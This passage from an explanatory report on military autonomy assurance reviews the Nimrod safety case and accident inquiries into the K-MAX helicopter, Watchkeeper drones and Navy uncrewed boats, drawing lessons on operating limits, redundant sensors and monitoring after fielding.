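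Separate approvals for two conditions don't cover both conditions together. A truck that has passed at night and in a convoy may still fail in a convoy at night, for example because the tail lights of the truck ahead dazzle its camera. Commanders will also be tempted to use a truck outside its approved conditions. If it is approved for a lane only on dry ground and it starts to rain when a platoon is short of water, someone will want to send it anyway. The approval should state who may make that decision, and the truck should record that it drove outside its approved conditions so that testers can learn from the trip.

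### When the argument becomes paperwork

A long and expensive assurance case can still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry for the British government, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. It had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

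The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing its safety case became a matter of filling in forms. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The Independent reported that the review also blamed the Ministry of Defence for sacrificing safety to save money.

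A long safety record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an aircraft type has made 100,000 flights without a fire, the fire rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a fleet that makes 5,000 flights a year would have a fire about every seven years on average. A team that already believes its truck is safe can make a similar mistake with 2,995 good trips if it treats the assurance case as a description of something it already knows.

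One remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. In December 2009 Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness. But the Nimrod's safety case already had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, so appointing one is not enough. Reviewers also need the time and knowledge to find mistakes and the power to stop the approval. An army could test its reviewers by planting ten errors in an assurance case before they read it. If they find only six, they have probably missed some real errors too.

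Explicit counter-evidence also helps. The team could assign someone to write defeaters, and score that person's work by how many of them lead to a change in the truck, the tests or the claim. The approver should be suspicious if a case for a new kind of machine goes from first draft to approval without any such change.

Finally, the army can keep checking the claim after fielding. The Department of Defense expects to need this because testers often can't finish their work before deployment, and many of the worst failures are very rare. Twenty trucks that each make five trips a day complete 3,000 trips in a month, as many as the whole test campaign. If the army withdrew the trucks after they left their lanes three times in 1,000 trips, it would withdraw trucks that only just meet the requirement about 8% of the time, and fail to withdraw trucks that are ten times worse less than 1% of the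 time.

In a minefield, though, three departures could set off three mines. The army should watch for earlier signs, such as how often the monitor intervenes. An offset beyond the proof's 1.0 m limit is an even better sign. If a truck's log, checked against a second position source, shows an offset of 1.2 m, the truck is still inside its lane and has done no harm, but at least one assumption in the assurance case is false. The army can then stop the trucks until engineers find out which assumption failed.

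## What have trials and operations shown?

An assurance case predicts how a machine will behave in service, and accidents show where those predictions are wrong. Two of the most useful public accident records concern an American cargo helicopter and a British surveillance drone.

### A cargo helicopter in Afghanistan

Kaman Aerospace built the K-MAX helicopter for logging, and Lockheed Martin converted it to fly with or without a pilot. On 17 December 2011 an uncrewed K-MAX carried about 3,500 pounds (1.6 tonnes) of food and supplies between two bases in Afghanistan, according to Defense One's *Marines’ trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014). The Marine Corps had planned a six-month trial but extended it several times.

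The first detachment ended its tour in May 2012. Its two helicopters flew 485 sorties in 525 hours, all at night, and were fully mission capable 90% of the time, according to *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*, published by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). Weather accounted for half of the remaining 10%, and maintenance and scheduling for the other half. A pilot still had to climb in to start the engine and shut it down.

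The K-MAX helicopters had flown more than 1,950 sorties and delivered 4.5 million pounds (about 2,000 tonnes) of cargo by the time they returned home in 2014, according to Defense One. They could fly themselves to a set destination or take commands from a remote pilot, and these totals don't separate the two modes.

One helicopter crashed on the evening of 5 June 2013 while carrying 2,000 pounds of rations in a cargo net beneath it. KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) quotes a Marine spokesman as saying that it was flying to a predetermined location without a pilot's input. *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) uses the Marines' crash report to describe what happened next.

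The crew at Camp Bastion expected a 15 mph headwind near the landing zone, but the wind came from behind and the helicopter became unsteady. The crew tried to use the "weathervane" effect, in which the wind helps turn an aircraft to face it, but this didn't work. The helicopter's load swung further and further until the helicopter came down on the landing zone. Nobody was hurt. The helicopter was worth $11.1 million.

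The investigators concluded that the crew could have prevented the crash by intervening sooner. They also found that people near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the crew that the helicopter was out of control. But the helicopter also could not recover by itself because of "diverging conditions and its insufficient programming", according to the passage quoted in UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*.

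In a simplified example, a load on a 20 m line swings back and forth about once every nine seconds. If each swing is 20% wider than the last, a 5° swing grows to 10° after about 35 seconds and to 20° after another 35. An operator who waits 35 seconds to see whether the swinging dies out may therefore have to deal with a swing twice as wide.

The K-MAX had no limit on the swing of its load, so it depended on its crew as the fallback, but the crew were at another base and had out-of-date information about the wind. A testable limit might require the helicopter to stop descending and turn into the wind within five seconds if the load swings more than 10° twice in a row. The approach also needed a condition on wind direction, measured again before each descent.

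After the crash, the investigators recommended better communication with observers on the ground and training in how to respond to a swinging load. They also wanted crews to point the helicopter into the wind during automatic descents. The Marine Corps told the Washington Post that it had introduced procedures to address every finding. These changes make the crew better able to step in when the automation fails, but they don't enable the helicopter to recover without a crew.

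A month before the crash, the K-MAX had flown more than 1,000 missions in 16 months, according to The Washington Times (2013). Its final record was one crash in about 1,950 sorties, which still leaves the crash rate very uncertain. If the sorties were independent, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 1 in 410.

### Two landings that happened only in software

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of nearly 11 m and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Its crew sit in a container on the ground and send it commands, such as a destination, but an onboard computer moves the control surfaces. It is therefore neither fully autonomous nor remotely piloted like a model aircraft.

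Five Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. The first, WK031, crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 while operated by a civilian crew. The crew worried that the laser altimeter, which measures height, might give bad readings over a wet runway. A height discrepancy would make the aircraft abandon its approach, so they selected an override, according to FlightGlobal, as well as a "master override" that disabled all the automatic safety aborts.

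Turbulence during a Watchkeeper aircraft's final approach caused its computer to register a touchdown while it was still in the air. The aircraft then pitched into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*.

Watchkeeper's computer could not sense a landing directly, so it inferred one from altitude and acceleration, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). A gust can jolt a low-flying aircraft in a way that resembles a touchdown. Watchkeeper had a nosewheel switch, but engineers used it only to stop the radar and laser from transmitting on the ground.

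The Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016) dates the crash of another Watchkeeper, WK006, at Boscombe Down to 2 November 2015. The ministry did not publish its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) until the following August, although people there may have known its findings sooner.

The WK006 inquiry also examined false touchdowns. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, wrote that flying with the flawed logic carried "an undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would trigger it. He added that the manufacturer's documents wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft.

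Both the landing logic and the stated operating conditions were therefore at fault. A better landing rule would require at least two independent signs of contact, such as the wheel switch and the altimeter, before the aircraft lowered its nose. Turbulence can shake an aircraft but is much less likely to press a wheel switch. If the rule were too strict, though, a stuck switch might prevent an aircraft on the runway from ever registering that it had landed, and the aircraft might try to take off again.

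The override on WK031 shows how false alarms can lead crews to disable protection. The crew expected the altimeter to trigger a needless abort, so they removed the protection in advance. An override that ignored only the doubtful altimeter would have left the other aborts working, though the published accounts don't establish that any of them would have saved the aircraft.

### A speed reading that went the wrong way

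The best-documented case is WK042, which crashed into Cardigan Bay on 3 February 2017. Thales, the manufacturer, was testing the aircraft's ice protection and had deliberately sent it into cold cloud. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) gives a detailed timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:07 | Take-off |
| 10:39 | First caution about the airspeed sensors, which clears after 14 seconds |
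| 10:50 | The crew start a descent from 8,800 ft because the wind has reached its 45-knot limit |
| 10:56 | Recorded airspeed becomes unreliable |
| 11:02 | First automatic manoeuvre to protect the aircraft from unsafe flight |
| 11:05 | The nose begins to pitch up and down, about once every 27 seconds |
| 11:11 | The computer rejects all its airspeed measurements for the first time |
| 11:15 | The aircraft stalls, meaning that its wings lose lift, and spins into the sea |

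The inquiry ruled out ice on the aircraft as a factor. The problem was more likely water in the *pitot probes*, tubes that face into the airflow and measure its pressure. The computer subtracts the surrounding air's static pressure and calculates the airspeed from the difference:

airspeed = √(2 × (total pressure − static pressure) / 1.225)

Here pressure is in pascals, speed is in metres per second, and 1.225 is the density of air at sea level in kilograms per cubic metre.

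If water seals a probe, the total pressure inside it stays fixed, but the static pressure still changes with height. Suppose this happens to an aircraft flying at 70 knots at about 3,300 ft. If it climbs 200 ft at the same speed, the static pressure falls by about 660 pascals and the calculated airspeed rises to 95 knots. If it descends 200 ft instead, the calculated airspeed falls to 28 knots. WK042 was gaining and losing about 200 ft on each cycle, although its blockages were less steady than the one in this example.

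Such an error can reverse the effect of feedback. When an aircraft flies too fast, software can slow it by raising the nose and reducing power. With a sealed probe, the aircraft climbs as its nose rises, so the airspeed reading increases even as the true speed drops. The software then slows the aircraft further and may bring it close to a stall. During a descent, the same error can make the software speed up an aircraft that is already going too fast.

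WK042's recorded airspeed rose while its nose was up and its engine was slowing down, which the investigators judged physically impossible. They checked the other instruments, found no sign of a fault in the pitch or engine readings, and concluded that the recorded airspeed was wrong.

### Why the backups didn't help

WK042 had two pitot probes, of different designs and in different places. Its computer compared the pressure measurements with each other and with estimated values, rejected any that looked wrong, and averaged the rest. This works well when one probe fails, but cloud and rain blocked both. When the computer rejected all four of its total-pressure measurements, it went back to using the average of all four.

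The computer also estimated airspeed from other data, but its designers had not made this estimate a backup for the probes. The investigators later made a similar check by taking the aircraft's speed and direction over the ground from its satellite positions and subtracting the wind, which they estimated from weather radar. An aircraft in flight may not have such good wind data, but a rough estimate could still expose an error of 30 or 40 knots.

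The false airspeed affected other calculations too. Soon after 11:00 the computer recorded that the wind had shifted by more than 70 degrees and strengthened from 37 to 53 knots within 27 seconds. Engineers at first suspected a violent gust had damaged the tail. The Met Office found no evidence of such a gust, and the investigators concluded the recorded wind was almost certainly wrong, since the computer had calculated it from the airspeed.

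*Flight envelope protection*, which was meant to keep the aircraft from unsafe speeds and angles, relied on the same data. It intervened more than 30 times in the last ten minutes. The Defence Safety Authority judged that its responses were correct for the readings it received but wrong for the aircraft's real situation. The aircraft accepted no commands from the crew during these manoeuvres.

The crew kept the aircraft over the sea by repeatedly sending it new coordinates, which the investigators considered the safest option. The commander later said he had taken the warnings as a sign that both probes might be blocked, but thought the pitching might come from air flowing over the mountains. Frequent cautions added to the difficulty by distracting the crew. Between take-off and 11:03 the ground station displayed 31 cautions about radio link failures, about one every two minutes. The crew's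 reference cards ran to 265 pages, compared with 80 for an Army Wildcat helicopter.

WK042 was within its permitted operating conditions when both probes became blocked. Its flight permit advised caution in rain of 8 mm an hour, but the recorded rain never exceeded 5 mm an hour. The investigators found that the time the aircraft had spent in cloud and rain made the accident more likely, so a limit on rainfall alone was not enough. They recommended a more robust way to measure airspeed, and simulations of the whole system with many more combinations of weather and sensor inputs.

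Two previous flights had produced cautions about the airspeed sensors. The inquiry analysed the data from those flights and found that Thales in the UK did not fully understand how the software rejected bad measurements. Testing the software with both probes blocked might have exposed the weakness before the aircraft flew.

Seven weeks later, on 24 March 2017, WK043 also crashed in Cardigan Bay (Defence Safety Authority, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay*, 2019). According to Janes, the two inquiries together revealed shortcomings in Watchkeeper's flight-control system and its ability to operate in cold weather. WK050 crashed at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018.

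### Uncrewed boats off California

The US Navy had at least two accidents with uncrewed boats in the summer of 2025. In August, Reuters reported that a boat made by Saronic had stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies hit the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. This capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water, but rescuers recovered him.

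An unnamed source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired the technology, then paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

This is much weaker evidence than an official inquiry, because it doesn't establish what each boat's sensors detected or which command started the engine. It does suggest two limits. A boat under tow should have its engine physically disconnected from its software, so that no message can start it. A moving boat should keep a minimum distance from any solid object, whether or not that object is transmitting its position, since a stalled boat may not be.

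### What recent trials add

The Marines' shipboard flights with the TRV-150C and the Army's resupply trials in Hawaii show that newer machines are now being tested in realistic conditions. Inside Unmanned Systems also has a photo of a Cessna 208, a small cargo plane, flying autonomously over the Pacific during a military exercise. But a successful flight is hard to interpret unless we know how many attempts were made and how many times a person had to step in.

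Suppose a convoy of ten autonomous trucks completes a 50 km route, and safety drivers take the wheel five times. The trucks have driven 500 km in total, or 100 km per intervention. The reasons for the interventions also matter. Five at the same washed-out bend may require only a change of route, but five unexplained swerves would be a reason to stop the trial. An army should also count the distance covered by soldier-driven lead trucks separately, because it doesn't measure how well the software drives.

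In Ukraine, ground robots carry food and ammunition to positions that are too dangerous for drivers, but remote operators steer most of them. A successful delivery therefore shows that the vehicle, the radio link and the operator worked. It reveals little about how software would have chosen a path over the same terrain. Whether more autonomy could have prevented a loss depends on the cause. It might have saved a robot that stopped because jamming cut its radio link, but better driving software might have made no difference to one that an enemy drone hit on an open road.

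Ukrainian experience is still useful for specifying operating conditions, because an autonomous truck would face the same craters, jamming and attacks. If engineers had logs from remotely controlled robots, they could measure how often the link fails and for how long, then use those figures as test conditions.

### Comparing the causes

The investigators' findings on four of these accidents are detailed enough to compare:

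| Accident | Condition | False assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-MAX, 2013 | Tailwind and a swinging load | The wind would come from ahead, and the crew could step in soon enough | The swing grew until the helicopter crashed |
| WK031, 2014 | Turbulence near the runway | Low height and a jolt mean that the aircraft has landed | The aircraft pitched into the ground |
| WK006, 2015 | Approach to land | The landing logic would register only real landings | The aircraft crashed |
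| WK042, 2017 | Long flight in cloud and rain | The two probes would not both become blocked | The software stalled the aircraft |

None of the four appears to have begun with a broken part. In three, the equipment worked as designed but the designers or crew had made a false assumption. WK042 is harder to classify. Its probes were serviceable and their heaters were on, but they stopped measuring correctly once moisture blocked them. That could be counted as a component fault, but the designers had also assumed that at least one probe would keep working.

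The Navy accidents and the last two Watchkeeper losses are not in this count, because the accounts above don't trace their causes closely enough.

The crews' roles varied. The K-MAX crew intervened too late, and the WK031 crew had switched off the automatic protection beforehand. The WK042 crew sent repeated commands, but the aircraft did not act on any that arrived during a protective manoeuvre. Having a person in charge would therefore not have been enough in any of these cases without correct information, enough time and a command that the machine would accept.

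Four accidents are far too few to show that three-quarters of all autonomy failures come from false assumptions, and three of the four involved the same type of aircraft. The sample is also biased, because an expensive crash leads to an inquiry while a robot stuck in a ditch may lead only to a repair order. Near misses are even easier to overlook, although two earlier Watchkeeper flights had contained useful warnings.

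The software is also old. Thales won the Watchkeeper contract in 2005, and the K-MAX reached Afghanistan in 2011. A modern truck that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles may fail in ways that neither aircraft could. Newer machines may also be better protected against the faults described here, but a buyer would have to check this by blocking both sensors, reversing the wind or simulating a jolt just before landing.

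WK042's onboard computer sank with the aircraft, so investigators had to rely mainly on the more limited data stored on the ground. They recommended that the ministry make future wrecks easier to find and consider using the onboard computer as a flight recorder. For an autonomous truck, the equivalent would be a log that survives a crash and records each sensor reading, command and human intervention. If armies published the number of interventions along with the distance driven, outsiders could compare systems without waiting for an accident.
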